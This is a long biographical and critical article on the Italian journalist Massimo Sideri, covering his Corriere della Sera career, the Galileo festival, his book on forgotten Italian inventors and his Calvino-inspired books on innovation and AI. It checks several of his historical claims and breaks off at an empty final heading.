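# Massimo Sideri: Career, Journalism and Books on Innovation

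## Who is Massimo Sideri, and what has he done at the Corriere della Sera?

Massimo Sideri is an Italian journalist who writes on innovation, science and economics for the Corriere della Sera, Italy's most widely read general newspaper. He works there as a correspondent (*inviato*, a senior reporter who goes out to cover stories and has no fixed desk) and columnist (*editorialista*). For five years he also ran Corriere Innovazione, the paper's innovation magazine. He has taught at the University of Trento and at Luiss University in Rome. His books include *La sindrome di Eustachio*, on forgotten Italian inventors, and *The Grammar of Innovation*, which he wrote with the management scholar Andrea Prencipe.

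Eugenio Torelli Viollier founded the Corriere in Milan in 1876, and Italy marked its 150th anniversary with a stamp in March 2026, according to Poste Italiane's *Corriere della Sera* (2026). On 5 December, Cecconi (2026) reported in *Corriere della Sera e il caso Stefano Barigelli* that 87.5% of the paper's journalists had rejected Barigelli's appointment as editor and that their union committee had called a strike.

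### Arrival at the paper

Most of the published information about Sideri's life is in short biographies from conferences and booksellers, which leave out his education and first jobs. The fullest, *Massimo Sideri*, from the conference series The Future of Science, introduces him as "Innovation Editor and Columnist at the Corriere della Sera since 2000". This could mean either that he joined the paper in 2000 or that he was already there and took that title in 2000.

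The first reading is more likely. Corriere Innovazione did not exist until about 2013, and as late as April 2015 the organisers of a festival he directed introduced him only as a Corriere "journalist and commentator". The biography mentions the same festival, so it dates from 2015 or later and probably pairs the title he held when it was written with the year he arrived. No dated record from 2000 confirms this inference.

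The Future of Science lists his subjects as innovation, media, technology, artificial intelligence, connected devices, computer crime and "financial troubles". It also lists two weekly columns in the Corriere, one on labour and one on innovation called "Smart economy", and articles for three of the group's magazines, Sette, Io Donna and Style. It gives no dates for any of this work, so it is unclear when he moved from reporting on finance and crime to reporting on innovation. His books are a better guide because they are dated and stay close to subjects he was covering.

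### The early books

*Come salvarsi dal posto fisso* (Albatros, 2007) is related to his labour column. The title means "how to save yourself from the permanent job", a joke in Italy, where the *posto fisso* is a traditional ambition. Sideri and Simone Scelsa then wrote the thriller *Free Press* (Baldini Castoldi Dalai, 2010). Italians use the English phrase "free press" for giveaway newspapers, which suggests that the setting came from his media reporting.

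*Banda stretta* (Rizzoli, 2011), the most substantial of the early books, grew out of a political argument that had been running for two years. The title means "narrow band", the opposite of *banda larga*, broadband. Sideri wrote the book with Francesco Caio, a telecommunications executive whom the Berlusconi government had asked to examine the national network. *Portare l'Italia verso la leadership europea nella banda larga* (Caio, 2009), which presented his conclusions to the Ministry of Economic Development in March 2009, identified two problems. Some Italians had no usable connection, which called for extending coverage. The rest depended on an ageing network that would have to move towards fibre.

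According to Blitz Quotidiano, Caio's report found that 12% of the population could not get a fast connection, while official estimates from Telecom Italia, the former state monopoly, put the figure at 2%. The gap was partly due to definitions, because the report dismissed as a bluff the practice of counting lines slower than one megabit per second as broadband. Lines sold as 20-megabit connections seldom exceeded 10. Caio estimated that bringing access to 99% of Italians would cost between €1.2 billion and €1.3 billion, and he warned that the old copper network was also running out of capacity.

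The following year, in VareseNews' *La banda larga è la via per lo sviluppo* (2010), he rejected the objection that Italians did not want faster connections, saying that demand already existed and there were no excuses. Everyday objects, he said, now had built-in memory and needed a network to connect to. Because networks take years to build, he argued that the country needed to plan for the long term and involve politicians and everyone else with a stake, all of them open about their interests.

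The only available account of the book's argument is a sales description, Bazzacco's *Banda stretta*, which begins with how people feel about technology. According to this description, few Italians have a clear idea of what the web has changed. When they hear the promise of a revolutionary innovation at home or at work, they fear that they will soon be inadequate, and then obsolete. Caio and Sideri reply that no skill people have today will be useless in the future. They offer readers mental tools and a method for understanding digital progress without being overwhelmed by it, then turn to the structural needs that Italy should put first.

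That is a large promise about skills, and the description gives no reasons for it. The emphasis is also a little surprising given Caio's own speeches. If demand already existed in 2010, the obstacles were cables and politics, and the public's state of mind should have mattered less. The psychological half of the book may be Sideri's, because he has kept making the point under his own name. After the government of Enrico Letta (2013–14) commissioned a second report from Caio, Sideri covered it for the Corriere. In his article, which Blitz Quotidiano quoted, he recalled that the 2009 report had diagnosed the Telecom network with "osteoporosis" and that a minister had brushed Caio off by saying that people talked about broadband even in bars. Sideri commented that Italy had mistaken broadband for an enemy. By then he had published a book with Caio, which is relevant when reading his coverage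 of the subject.

By the time of that second report, Caio was also the government's commissioner for the digital agenda, and he told Blitz Quotidiano that Italy was late but could catch up. The country had met the earliest European target, nearly complete coverage at 2 megabits per second by December 2013. That speed was modest, only twice what he had declined to call broadband in his first report. He expected to need both private and public money to meet the two harder targets, which called for much faster connections by 2020.

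In the same period Sideri wrote what The Future of Science calls instant books on the death of Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, which the Corriere published itself. *Tecnologismi* (Sonzogno, 2013) followed. Its subtitle, *Posologia e precauzioni per l'uso dei social network*, imitates the leaflet in a box of medicine: dosage and precautions for the use of social networks. The image stayed with him. Six years later, when ADESSO's *Intervista a Massimo Sideri* (2019) asked him to name three things he disliked, he began with the obsession with technology, which he said was fine in the right doses. (The others were shouted debates and bad cooking.)

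### Corriere Innovazione

Two later biographies, in The Portobello Bookshop's *The Grammar of Innovation* and Taobuk's *Massimo Sideri*, credit Sideri with founding the magazine Corriere Innovazione. A January 2014 article in the Corriere's regional paper Corriere del Veneto, *Il lavoro del futuro, Severgnini oggi al Bo*, announced that the magazine was returning to newsstands after its first year, which puts its launch at about the start of 2013. Before that return, it had circulated in Italy's north-east. The article named Sideri among the magazine's contributors, alongside the sociologist Massimiano Bucchi and others, but did not call him its editor or founder. In April 2015 the editor was Giuseppe Di Piazza.

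So Sideri did not start the title from nothing, or at least nobody said at the time that he did. He may have founded the monthly version, since the 2014 magazine came out every two months and both biographies call the publication they credit to him a "monthly". No account of the changeover explains who decided what.

The magazine relaunched in 2014 with 68 pages, a new logo and the Corriere's name on the cover. Readers got it at no extra cost with the newspaper and its weekly magazine Sette. Corriere del Veneto promised that it would expand from the north-east to the rest of the country with the next issue. The cover story presented ten lines of research by Italian scientists, including delivery drones, an exoskeleton for patients relearning to walk and a technique for recreating the sense of touch. The editors timed it to the opening of Horizon 2020, the European Union's seven-year, €80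 billion research programme. Sections on society (social projects and "smart cities"), technology, people and systems followed, and some pages covered local founders in their twenties. Centro Studi CNI's *Rassegna stampa* (2015) indexed the articles of interest to engineers in an April 2015 issue. They included a survey of Italy's technological gaps and profiles of an engineer working on traffic and two others redesigning vehicle suspensions.

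The earliest dated evidence of Sideri in charge of Corriere Innovazione is *L'agenda digitale del Paese ITALIA 2019* (2018), the programme for an event in Milan on 30 November, which lists him as host and as the magazine's *responsabile editoriale*, or editorial head. By then the magazine was also running live events. The day opened with a "digital breakfast" with the astronaut Maurizio Cheli. Six working groups, each including a Corriere journalist, then met in private to discuss subjects chosen by Corriere Innovazione and the consulting firm Bip: the circular economy, flexible energy, talent, automated industry, interconnection, and technologies with both civil and military uses. The afternoon was open to the public and featured the geneticist Luigi Naldini on DNA, the virologist Ilaria Capua, the founder of the online fashion retailer Yoox, and the rock band Subsonica.

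According to an undated interview in the online magazine Morning Future, Sideri's daily problem was how to talk to the general public about innovation without falling into a quarrel between progressives and conservatives. The September 2020 issue is a fair example of his approach. It came out free with the Friday paper and in a digital edition, and Cruciani (2020), in *«lezioni italiane» di Italo Calvino*, listed its contents in the Corriere two days earlier. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had tested the language model GPT-3 and reported that it wrote impressively but failed badly at mathematics, ethics and meaning. An investigation asked whether people could recover control of their personal data. Bucchi explained why the Segway scooter had flopped, and another writer described hackers in England who had obtained the medical data of Tour de France cyclists. The issue also included interviews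 with the pianist Lang Lang and the singer Paolo Conte, a report on 3D-printed houses, and a one-page illustrated summary of Galileo's *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems*. Sideri and Prencipe contributed an essay on quickness, taking its theme from one of the *Six Memos*, Italo Calvino's lectures on literary values.

The range is wide for a technology supplement, and much of it has little to do with technology companies. Cruciani was writing for the newspaper that published the magazine, so her article shows what the editors wanted readers to notice but doesn't indicate how many people read the magazine.

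Taobuk, a book festival in Sicily, says that he directed the monthly for five years, and The Portobello Bookshop calls him its former editor-in-chief. Neither gives dates, but dated records show that he was in charge in November 2018 and still in charge in September 2020. A five-year term that includes both dates must have begun between the autumn of 2015 and late 2018, and ended between the autumn of 2020 and late 2023. Neither biography names a successor or says what happened to the magazine after he left.

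### The Galileo festival

Sideri's other long commitment in these years was the Galileo innovation festival in Padua. Università di Padova's press release *Ricerca e impresa s'incontrano* (2015) announced him as its new director from the third edition, on 17–19 April 2015. The regional news company VeneziePost and the CUOA Business School promoted the event, with Corriere Innovazione as media partner. It was meant to bring university researchers and companies together on projects that could become products fairly soon.

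In the press release, Sideri returned to the theme of *Banda stretta*. He said that innovation in Italy "is often seen as an enemy" because most people wrongly believe it will shut them out, and that the festival existed to show them otherwise. His three-day programme had about 50 speakers, including Massimo Banzi, who founded the Arduino electronics project; the geneticist Edoardo Boncinelli; and Caio, by then chief executive of the Italian post office, who came to discuss the national digital agenda. Sessions covered biotechnology, the humanoid robot iCub and tax relief on patents. More than 100 young people spent the three days in a workshop drafting guidelines on university, internships and work.

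For the fourth edition, in May 2016, he told Corriere del Veneto (2016) that the festival was becoming international and was above all a cultural event about changes in everyday life. He added that nanotechnology, robotics, biotechnology and new materials would open new careers to young people. Tom Hockaday, who had run the University of Oxford's technology-transfer company, gave the opening lecture. The University of Padua used the occasion to launch a company on the Oxford model, with about 200 existing patents to sell. Its departments also filled a temporary "innovation village" in the city centre, where visitors could try out their work.

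ADESSO, a magazine for German speakers learning Italian, still described Sideri as the festival's director in September 2019. He had left by April 2024, when Parlamento Europeo (2024) listed Giovanni Caprara, another Corriere columnist, as scientific director. The festival has continued under new promoters, and Turismo Padova's *Galileo Festival of Science and Innovation* advertised a fourteenth edition starting on 8 May 2026.

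### Teaching, publishing and present role

The earliest record of his teaching is from 2019, when ADESSO described him as a lecturer at the University of Trento, without naming a subject. In October 2020, *Il master sull'innovazione* (Cimpanelli, 2020) described him as scientific director of an executive master's course in innovation management at RCS Academy, the business school of the Corriere's publishing group. The course was for working managers who wanted to change how their companies operated, and Corriere Innovazione and Bip, the consulting firm from the 2018 event, helped to design it. His most recent post is at Luiss. Taobuk calls him professor of the history of innovation there, while The Portobello Bookshop gives the fuller title of adjunct professor of the socio-economic history of innovation. Adjunct means that he teaches on contract while keeping his job as a journalist. Neither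 the date of the appointment nor a syllabus is public.

He has also been innovation editor at the Venetian book publisher Marsilio and belonged to the life-sciences section of the Ambrosetti Technology Forum, according to The Future of Science. It gives no dates for either role and doesn't list the titles he handled at Marsilio.

The latest evidence suggests that Sideri is a correspondent and columnist at the Corriere. The Portobello Bookshop, Taobuk and CNR, Italy's National Research Council, all describe him this way. CNR does so in the programme for a Milan conference on the digital economy that he chaired. All three descriptions are undated, though the bookshop's and Taobuk's clearly come after his time at the magazine. The Future of Science credits him with several awards and The Portobello Bookshop with several journalism awards, but neither names one.

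## What does his book on forgotten Italian inventors argue, and does it hold up?

*La sindrome di Eustachio* (Sideri, 2017) collects inventions and discoveries that Sideri credits to Italians and believes most Italians know nothing about. Bompiani published the 176-page book in May 2017, with a subtitle that means "an Italian history of forgotten discoveries". According to the sales summary, innovation was Italian for a long time and still is, but Italians have forgotten this or never knew it because of propaganda from Silicon Valley, which deliberately confuses innovation with commercial success. The examples include spectacles, the vacuum, the piano, the pencil, copyright, pocket books, the microchip and stem cells.

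Sideri explained the thinking behind the book in two interviews, where he also made some sweeping claims. Interview answers should be judged a little less strictly than a printed chapter, but he has since repeated several of these claims.

### The Eustachio syndrome

Bartolomeo Eustachi, or Eustachio, was a sixteenth-century anatomist who described the narrow tubes connecting the middle ear to the back of the throat. Sideri told Morning Future that almost nobody would have heard of Eustachi if the tubes did not carry his name. Sideri uses the ear as a metaphor, saying that Italians have gone deaf to their own culture and science, while Americans are exceptionally good at promoting themselves, perhaps better than they are at innovating.

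In the same answer, as Morning Future printed it, Sideri calls Eustachi a professor at the University of Padua, but Eustachi taught in Rome, at the university now called La Sapienza. The slip is understandable, because Padua had the more famous school of anatomy and Gabriele Falloppio, after whom the fallopian tubes are named, taught there. Eustachi's real career would have supported the argument better. He had 47 anatomical plates ready by 1552 but published only eight, and the others remained unpublished until the pope's physician, Giovanni Maria Lancisi, printed them in 1714.

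Sideri says the book began with his own ignorance. He told ADESSO that plaques around Italy, which he reads avidly, helped him discover a long list of inventions he had known nothing about. He later decided that the ignorance was collective. He blames schools, which he says rarely discuss Italian scientists apart from the most famous, such as Galileo. He suspects a broader reticence towards science is behind this, and offered Italy's arguments over vaccines as a sign of it. The vaccine arguments are thin evidence, because the United States has had the same ones and still celebrates its inventors.

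He also blames the distance between scientists and entrepreneurs, who he says live in silos, when large companies come from dialogue between them. He considers this Italy's biggest problem and advises young inventors not to be afraid of talking to businesspeople. This would explain why Italy earned little from its inventions, but only indirectly why it forgot them. The argument also fits poorly with the complaint about Silicon Valley, because if commercial success is the wrong measure of innovation, it's odd to fault Italy for lacking it.

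### Torricelli and the vacuum

When ADESSO asked Sideri for the most forgotten Italian invention, he chose the vacuum. In 1643 or 1644 Evangelista Torricelli, a follower of Galileo, devised an experiment with a glass tube about a metre long and closed at one end. The experimenter filled the tube with mercury and turned it upside down in a basin of mercury. The mercury in the tube fell until the column stood about 76 centimetres high. No air had got into the top of the tube, so the gap above the mercury appeared to be empty. Torricelli reasoned that the weight of the atmosphere, pressing on the mercury in the basin, held the column up.

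Sideri is right that Torricelli's experiment came before the work of Blaise Pascal, who repeated it in France in 1646. Two years later, Pascal had his brother-in-law carry the apparatus up a mountain, where the mercury column was shorter, as Torricelli's explanation predicted.

The rest of the claim is less precise. Sideri calls Aristotle's denial of the vacuum the biggest fake news in history, but Aristotle gave arguments for it, and the ancient atomists disagreed with him at the time. Torricelli's tube didn't settle the debate at once, since Descartes held that finer matter filled the gap. Sideri adds that without Torricelli there would be no light bulbs, televisions or computers, because all computing is based on the vacuum. Early bulbs, television tubes and the first electronic computers did need evacuated glass. Transistors later replaced the tubes in computers, though manufacturers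 still use vacuum chambers to make chips. Producing a useful vacuum also took an air pump, which Otto von Guericke built in Germany around 1650.

"Forgotten" is a strange word for Torricelli. Physicists named a unit of pressure, the torr, after him, and physics textbooks describe his experiment. Sideri may be more accurate if he means that people remember the barometer but have forgotten the philosophical dispute behind it.

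### The pencil, the pocket book and the microchip

Sideri uses the pencil as an example of an Italian idea that others turned into an industry. He told ADESSO that a married couple, the Bernacottis, invented the modern pencil, but that the French and the Germans knew how to industrialise it and built the brands everyone now recognises. He thinks Italians should have the humility to learn from this.

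Little is known about the Bernacottis. In the usual story, they hollowed out a stick of juniper around 1560 and slid a piece of graphite inside, but people generally repeat this without citing any document from the period. There is firmer evidence from 1565, when the Swiss naturalist Conrad Gessner published a picture of a writing tool with a wooden holder. The best graphite came from England. The French contribution went well beyond manufacturing, because in the 1790s Nicolas-Jacques Conté mixed powdered graphite with clay and fired it, which let makers control how hard the lead was. Even if the story about the Bernacottis is true, the modern pencil owes at least as much to Conté.

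Sideri said that only incunabula existed before Aldus Manutius, the Venetian printer, who could therefore be said to have invented modern publishing. But incunabula are books printed before 1501, and Manutius began publishing in the 1490s, so his own early books are incunabula too. From 1501 he issued the classics in a small format, without bulky commentary and in the new italic type, so that readers could carry Virgil around with them. Despite the confusion about dates, this was a real innovation and a good example for Sideri. The patent law he mentions is another, since Venice passed a general patent statute in 1474.

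"Microchip" is the least precise item on the list. The word normally means the integrated circuit, a set of electronic components made together on one piece of semiconductor, which two Americans, Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, developed separately in 1958 and 1959. The description of Sideri's podcast *Geni invisibili* ("invisible geniuses") is better, because it credits Federico Faggin with the microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on a single chip. Working in California, Faggin led the design of Intel's 4004, released in 1971, though he shared the work with Ted Hoff, Stanley Mazor and Masatoshi Shima. His case fits Sideri's remark to ADESSO that when so many Italians do excellent work abroad, there must be some sand in the country's gears.

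### Meucci and the telephone

ADESSO also asked Sideri whether the world credits Italy with anything it did not invent. He said no, and that Italians have the opposite problem. He said that Antonio Meucci had undoubtedly invented the telephone, that the US Congress had recognised this, and that anyone who checked the dates and documents would find an ugly story.

Meucci, born in Florence in 1808, worked in a theatre in Havana before moving to New York in 1850. The recognition Sideri has in mind is the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 269* (2002), which includes a short account of Meucci's life. Meucci connected the basement of his Staten Island home to his sick wife's bedroom and demonstrated his "teletrofono" in 1860. In December 1871 he filed a caveat, a one-year renewable notice that a patent application would follow. He was living on public assistance by the time he let it lapse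 after 1874. Alexander Graham Bell received his patent in March 1876.

Only the House passed this resolution, on 11 June 2002, and it did not have the force of law. It expressed only the House's opinion that Meucci's life and achievements deserved recognition and that "his work in the invention of the telephone" should be acknowledged. A similar U.S. Senate resolution, *S. Res. 223* (2003), went to the Judiciary Committee.

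The House implied more about Bell than it stated. It noted that he had experimented in the laboratory where Meucci's materials had been stored, and that the federal government had moved in 1887 to annul his patent for fraud. That case ended before any court decided who the true inventor was. The House added that Bell could not have received a patent if Meucci had been able to pay a $10 fee. Boucher (2012), in *Early telephone credit claims*, takes this last point to mean only that the caveat might have counted as earlier work against Bell's specific patent claims, not that Meucci invented the telephone.

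Members of Congress were less careful in their speeches, recorded in Congressional Record's *Honoring the Life and Achievements of 19th Century Italian-American Inventor Antonio Meucci* (2002). Jo Ann Davis, who brought the measure to the floor, called Meucci the true inventor and dated Bell's patent to 1887, eleven years too late. Nobody spoke against the resolution, according to History News Network's *News Flash* (2002), and it passed on a voice vote. Sideri's version of the event is common. IEEE-USA InSight (2008), a publication for American engineers, also reported that Congress had declared Meucci the inventor.

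Ten days later, Canada's House of Commons resolved by unanimous consent that Bell is the inventor of the telephone (*Journals No. 211*, 2002), so legislative votes evidently can't settle the question. One member mocked the "silly goings on" in Washington, according to openparliament.ca.

The historical dispute is largely about whether Meucci's device worked by electricity. In the 1880s the Bell company sued the Globe Telephone Company, whose case rested on Meucci. According to *Basilio Catania's Work on the History of the Telephone*, Judge William Wallace concluded that Meucci had fooled himself with a mechanical telephone, like the children's toy made from two cans and a taut string. Charles Cross of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had testified in support of this view. Bell's biographer Robert Bruce agreed, telling History News Network that Meucci had never understood the basic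 principles of the telephone.

Meucci's defenders have evidence too. Acoustics Today (2007) reported that people from Staten Island and New York swore they had spoken through his instruments. Catania, an Italian telecommunications engineer, argued in the Congressional Record (2001) that Cross may have deliberately left a reel of wire out of his test. Catania reasoned that with the reel in the line, sound could only have reached the receiver electrically. In *Dal telettrofono allo smartphone* (2026), Riccardo Meucci, a physicist at Italy's National Research Council, described the inventor's telephones as having a vibrating membrane coupled with a magnet and a coil, which would make them electrical. Although he belongs to the wider Meucci family, he calls the 2002 resolution symbolic.

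Meucci's caveat is securely dated to more than four years before Bell's patent, but as Boucher notes, critics find no meaningful explanation in it of how to turn sound into a varying electric current or back again. So the dates and documents Sideri recommends show that Meucci was trying to send voices along wires before Bell, but they leave plenty of room for doubt about whether he had an electric telephone.

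*Who Invented the Telephone?* (Beauchamp, 2010) explains how American courts picked Bell but doesn't argue for any one inventor. Meucci was one of many claimants. Sylvanus Cushman said he had heard frogs in a swamp through his apparatus in 1851, and the Pennsylvania mechanic Daniel Drawbaugh lost to Bell in the Supreme Court by four votes to three. Investors backed many of these men, including Meucci, because whoever broke Bell's patent could enter a very profitable business. When the federal government sued, its lawyers relied mainly on the German scientist Philipp Reis, so the lawsuit mentioned in the House resolution supports Meucci's claim less than a reader would suppose.

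### Does Italy forget more than other countries?

Sideri's cases are Italian, so they can show at most that Italians have forgotten some of their inventors. They can't show that Italians forget more than other people do, and there are reasons to doubt that. Beauchamp notes that Americans have no household-name inventor for the refrigerator or the television. He attributes Bell's fame partly to the famous controversy and partly to AT&T, the company that grew out of Bell's business and looked after his legacy for a century.

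This is good support for Sideri's complaint about science and business. It also makes the deafness metaphor less necessary, because a rich company had a reason to keep repeating Bell's name, and no comparable company did so for Meucci.

Italy has commemorated its inventors with plaques, exhibitions and books. In the 1930s the National Research Council (CNR), under Guglielmo Marconi, assembled a collection of Italian scientific and technical "firsts" for an international exhibition in Chicago. Mussolini wanted it as proof of what Italy had given to civilisation. Exhibitions and other events marked the bicentenary of Meucci's birth, as Angotti and Pelosi record in *Il Telefono & Dintorni*. For the 150th anniversary of Italian unification, the historian of technology Vittorio Marchis published a book of Italian inventions, which Altronovecento's *Vittorio Marchis 150 anni di invenzioni italiane*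 recommended for its attention to "minor" inventors.

Sideri could reply that if Italians remembered their inventors well, they wouldn't need to rediscover the same ones every generation. He may be right, but finding out would take a survey of what Italians know about their inventors, and the same survey in France or Germany.

Bucchi, the sociologist who wrote for Corriere Innovazione, sees invention differently. The cover text of one of his books, reproduced by Fondazione Bassetti (2015), describes innovation as a collective and winding process that cannot be reduced to the insight of an isolated genius. The history of the pencil seems to fit this description much better than it fits the story of a stolen Italian idea. If Bucchi is right, many disputes over which nation invented something first have no clear answer.

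### *Geni invisibili*

Sideri has continued the project in *Geni invisibili*, his podcast for the Corriere, which has run to at least 37 episodes. According to its description, listeners downloaded the first series more than 130,000 times. Like the book, the podcast argues that Italian inventors and scientists changed everyday life but that few people know about them. Some claims have become broader. Sideri told ADESSO that Claudio Bordignon carried out the first experiment on human blood-forming stem cells in 1992, while the podcast description credits Bordignon with biotechnology as a whole.

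The subjects have also widened to include the secrets of Stradivari's violins, the Higgs boson and its links with Italian science, and the origins of gelato. The third series, listed in Corriere della Sera's *Geni invisibili*, includes episodes on plant-like robots and growing vegetables in space. On 16 June 2024 it returned to the telephone with a twenty-minute episode called "Meucci, il padre del telefono" ("Meucci, the father of the telephone").

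## What does he say about innovation and artificial intelligence?

In his interview with Morning Future, which he gave while running Corriere Innovazione, Sideri complained of a "misconception squared" in which people treat innovation as another word for technology, and technology as another word for computers. Fire is a technology too, he said, and it may have changed the world even more than the internet.

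Sideri thinks people become anxious about changes they don't understand, and that journalists make the anxiety worse when they write about each technology in isolation or in language outsiders can't follow. His model is Piero Angela, who brought science to a mass audience on Italian public television, most famously with *Quark*, which began in 1981. Angela explained difficult subjects in ordinary words, sometimes with cartoons, and Sideri wants journalists to do the same for innovation.

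He also believes readers care much less about devices than about their social effects. Nobody is interested in how a microchip works, he said, until someone explains how it can change their life. Angela's career is a partial counterexample, since millions of Italians enjoyed watching him explain how things work.

When the interviewer asked for a definition of innovation, Sideri said none had satisfied him. He cited a remark by Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, that innovation is what no citizen wants from the state, no employee from the company and no family from its children. Sideri takes this to mean that innovation is change, and that people find it more reassuring to stay as they are. Because change has good and bad effects, he concluded that innovation "needs to be governed". He didn't say who should govern it or by what rules.

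Sideri calls himself reasonably hopeful about jobs and supports this with John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*. He describes it as a story about families who flocked to the big cities after the Great Depression. By the 1960s and 1970s Americans were generally better off, although old jobs had disappeared as new ones emerged. In fact, the novel's family leaves a farm in Oklahoma to look for work picking fruit and cotton in California. The actual plot is more relevant to Sideri's subject, because tractors help push the tenant farmers off the land. But it also weakens his case for optimism, because prosperity came decades later, too late for many of the people who had lost their farms.

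Sideri's remedy is education. He wants journalists to show readers where to find information and how to take up new opportunities, so that they don't get left behind. That should help people who have a realistic new job to go to, but it may not help when there are too few jobs. The family in Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* followed a handbill advertising work in California and found far more workers than jobs.

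Asked which authors to read, Sideri named Keynes, Rousseau, Marx and Schumpeter, who he said knew how to interpret times of change. Among living writers, he named the philosopher Luciano Floridi. From Silicon Valley he singled out only Jeff Bezos, whom he had interviewed and thought extraordinarily intelligent, but he said he wasn't fully convinced by the Amazon myth or by any of the Valley's big entrepreneurs. He was more interested in scientists about to start companies, preferably Italian ones.

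### The Calvino method

Sideri arrived at a definition of innovation with Andrea Prencipe, who was rector of Luiss when they began writing together. By September 2020 they were contributing to "lezioni italiane", a series in Corriere Innovazione. The name plays on *Lezioni americane*, the Italian title of Italo Calvino's *Six Memos for the Next Millennium*. Calvino was preparing these lectures for Harvard when he died in 1985, and in each one he praises a quality that he wanted literature to carry into the next millennium. Prencipe and Sideri applied the same qualities to innovation.

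Four books followed. Three have Italian titles that rework those of Calvino's fantasy trilogy, *The Baron in the Trees*, *The Cloven Viscount* and *The Nonexistent Knight*. *L'innovatore rampante* (2022), by Prencipe and Sideri with a preface by Floridi, adapts the title of *Il barone rampante* (*The Baron in the Trees*). It belongs with the others because it already sets each of the six qualities against its opposite. The fourth, *The Grammar of Innovation*, published in English by Palgrave Macmillan in 2024, develops the same scheme for academic readers, with examples from the history of technology and corporate strategy.

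In *The Calvino's Method as Grammar of Innovation*, the book's opening chapter, Prencipe and Sideri (2024) define innovation as change that generates value. The change may be technological, social, organisational or cultural, and the value may be financial, personal or educational. Technology often makes innovation possible, but they don't consider it necessary. This fits what Sideri told Morning Future.

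The word "value" makes the definition difficult to apply. If a company buys software that cuts its wage bill by changing employees' shifts at short notice, the owners gain and the employees lose. Whether the software counts as an innovation then depends on whose gains and losses are counted. Negroponte's joke shows this problem better than the definition does. The definition also fits Sideri's forgotten inventors poorly, because some of them created little value for anyone before a foreign company took over.

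Calvino said that in praising one quality he did not mean to reject its opposite. Prencipe and Sideri turn this into a procedure, the Calvino method, in which they pair each quality with its opposite and look for innovation in the tension between them. Their pairs are lightness and heaviness, quickness and slowness, exactness and indeterminacy, visibility and invisibility, multiplicity and uniqueness, and consistency and inconsistency. The last pair owes more to them than to Calvino, who died before writing the lecture on consistency. The sales description of the 2022 book puts "perhaps" before that pair and gives openness and closure as an alternative.

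Cruciani introduced their September 2020 essay on quickness to Corriere readers with the Latin phrase *festina lente*, "make haste slowly", and wrote that scientific progress depends on both speed and slowness. Calvino had taken the phrase as his motto. He noted that Aldus Manutius, the Venetian printer Sideri admires, illustrated it with a dolphin curled around an anchor. Calvino's lecture ends with a Chinese story in which the king asks an artist to draw a crab. The artist requests five years, a house and twelve servants, then another five years. After ten years, he draws a perfect crab with a single stroke.

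The first Covid-19 vaccines, which companies were still testing when the essay came out, show how someone might use the method. BioNTech and Pfizer went from the published genome of the virus to an authorised vaccine in less than eleven months. They could work that fast because of years of earlier research. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way to keep the immune system from overreacting to synthetic messenger RNA, the molecule these vaccines use. Other researchers spent years working out how to deliver it into cells. A manager who looked only at the eleven months might conclude that research needs shorter deadlines. Looking for the slow part as well shows why the manager should protect slow research in addition to organising quick trials.

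That is useful advice, but the method works best in hindsight. Almost any success has a slow part and a quick part, and so do many failures. Managers also need to know how much slow research to pay for and when to give up on it. Calvino's king had the same problem when, after five years, he had no crab and could not tell whether another five would produce one. Management scholars have long worked with a similar distinction, set out by James March in 1991, between exploring new possibilities and exploiting what an organisation already does well. Some have tried to measure the right balance between the two.

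Calvino probably adds a richer vocabulary and some memorable images. Prencipe goes further and argues that innovation needs literature, according to La Voce di New York's *Casa Italiana Zerilli-Marimò to Host Event Exploring the Grammar of Innovation* (2025), which announced a public discussion at New York University. *Is Innovation Grammatically Correct?*, from the Italian Cultural Institute in London, describes a similar evening planned for that month, with a round table including an entrepreneur, a corporate manager and management scholars. These audiences suit the book, which seems better at starting a conversation between disciplines than at settling a question within one.

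### The cloven viscount

In Calvino's *The Cloven Viscount*, a cannonball splits a nobleman into a wicked half and a virtuous half, and both make their neighbours miserable until a doctor rejoins them. In *Il visconte cibernetico*, Prencipe and Sideri (2023) apply their method to AI. The book's sales description raises two questions: whether AI will enrich humanity or threaten its existence, and whether it will make knowledge easier to acquire or trivialise it. According to the description, these opposites coexist, and people must understand them to handle their future.

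The method suits the question about knowledge. One student can use a chatbot to understand a difficult proof, while another uses it to avoid reading the proof. Both are happening now, and a teacher can influence which is more common.

It suits existential risk much less well. If AI caused human extinction, the enrichment of humanity would end too. People who worry about extinction want to know how likely it is and what would make it less likely. Pairing it with enrichment doesn't help with either question, and may suggest that the sensible position is somewhere in the middle.

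Calvino wrote more directly about thinking machines in "Cybernetics and Ghosts", a 1967 lecture in which he imagined, without alarm, a computer that could write literature. He thought such a machine could try endless combinations of words, but that a combination became literature only through its effect on a human reader with a history and an unconscious. The word "cibernetico" in the 2023 title may allude to this lecture. The lecture is a better starting point than the viscount for discussing language models, because in it Calvino asked what a writing machine could and couldn't do.

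### The empty knight

The hero of *The Nonexistent Knight* is Agilulfo, an officer in Charlemagne's army whose spotless white armour is empty. He says he exists by willpower and faith in the cause, and he carries out his duties more strictly than any knight with a body.

*Il cavaliere artificiale* (Prencipe and Sideri, 2025) compares AI with the knight Agilulfo. According to the sales description, AI has no physical presence but, like Agilulfo, has real effects. Algorithms select the information people see, automation is changing whole industries, and AI systems simulate emotions and help doctors with diagnoses. Prencipe and Sideri ask how people can come to terms with something so influential that they cannot see, and they think literature can help.

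The comparison works well for effects that people don't notice. A bank's scoring system can turn someone down for a loan without that person ever learning that the system exists. The comparison also shows that a machine can change people's lives without a humanlike body or a human soul, which might be a useful correction for readers who put off worrying about AI until it becomes conscious.

The comparison works less well as an account of what AI is. Agilulfo has a mind but no body, and his emotions are real. He is proud of his record and envies people who can sleep. Chatbots pose nearly the reverse puzzle, because they run on physical machines and talk fluently about feelings, but nobody knows whether they experience anything. The description's example of simulated emotions therefore fits the knight badly.

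Agilulfo also has no maker, whereas companies design AI systems, sell access to them and change them when they choose. Thinking of AI as armour that moves by itself makes it easy to forget these companies, but any government that wanted to regulate AI would have to start with them.

The physicist Borroni Barale compared AI with Calvino's knight before Prencipe and Sideri did, in *Intelligenza inesistente* ("nonexistent intelligence", 2023). The book's opening pages are much more hostile to the industry. They criticise AI for occupying public debate and absorbing Silicon Valley's money after earlier infatuations such as the metaverse. Borroni Barale seems to use the empty armour to question whether the intelligence exists, while Prencipe and Sideri are more interested in what the armour does.

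### The weight of an email

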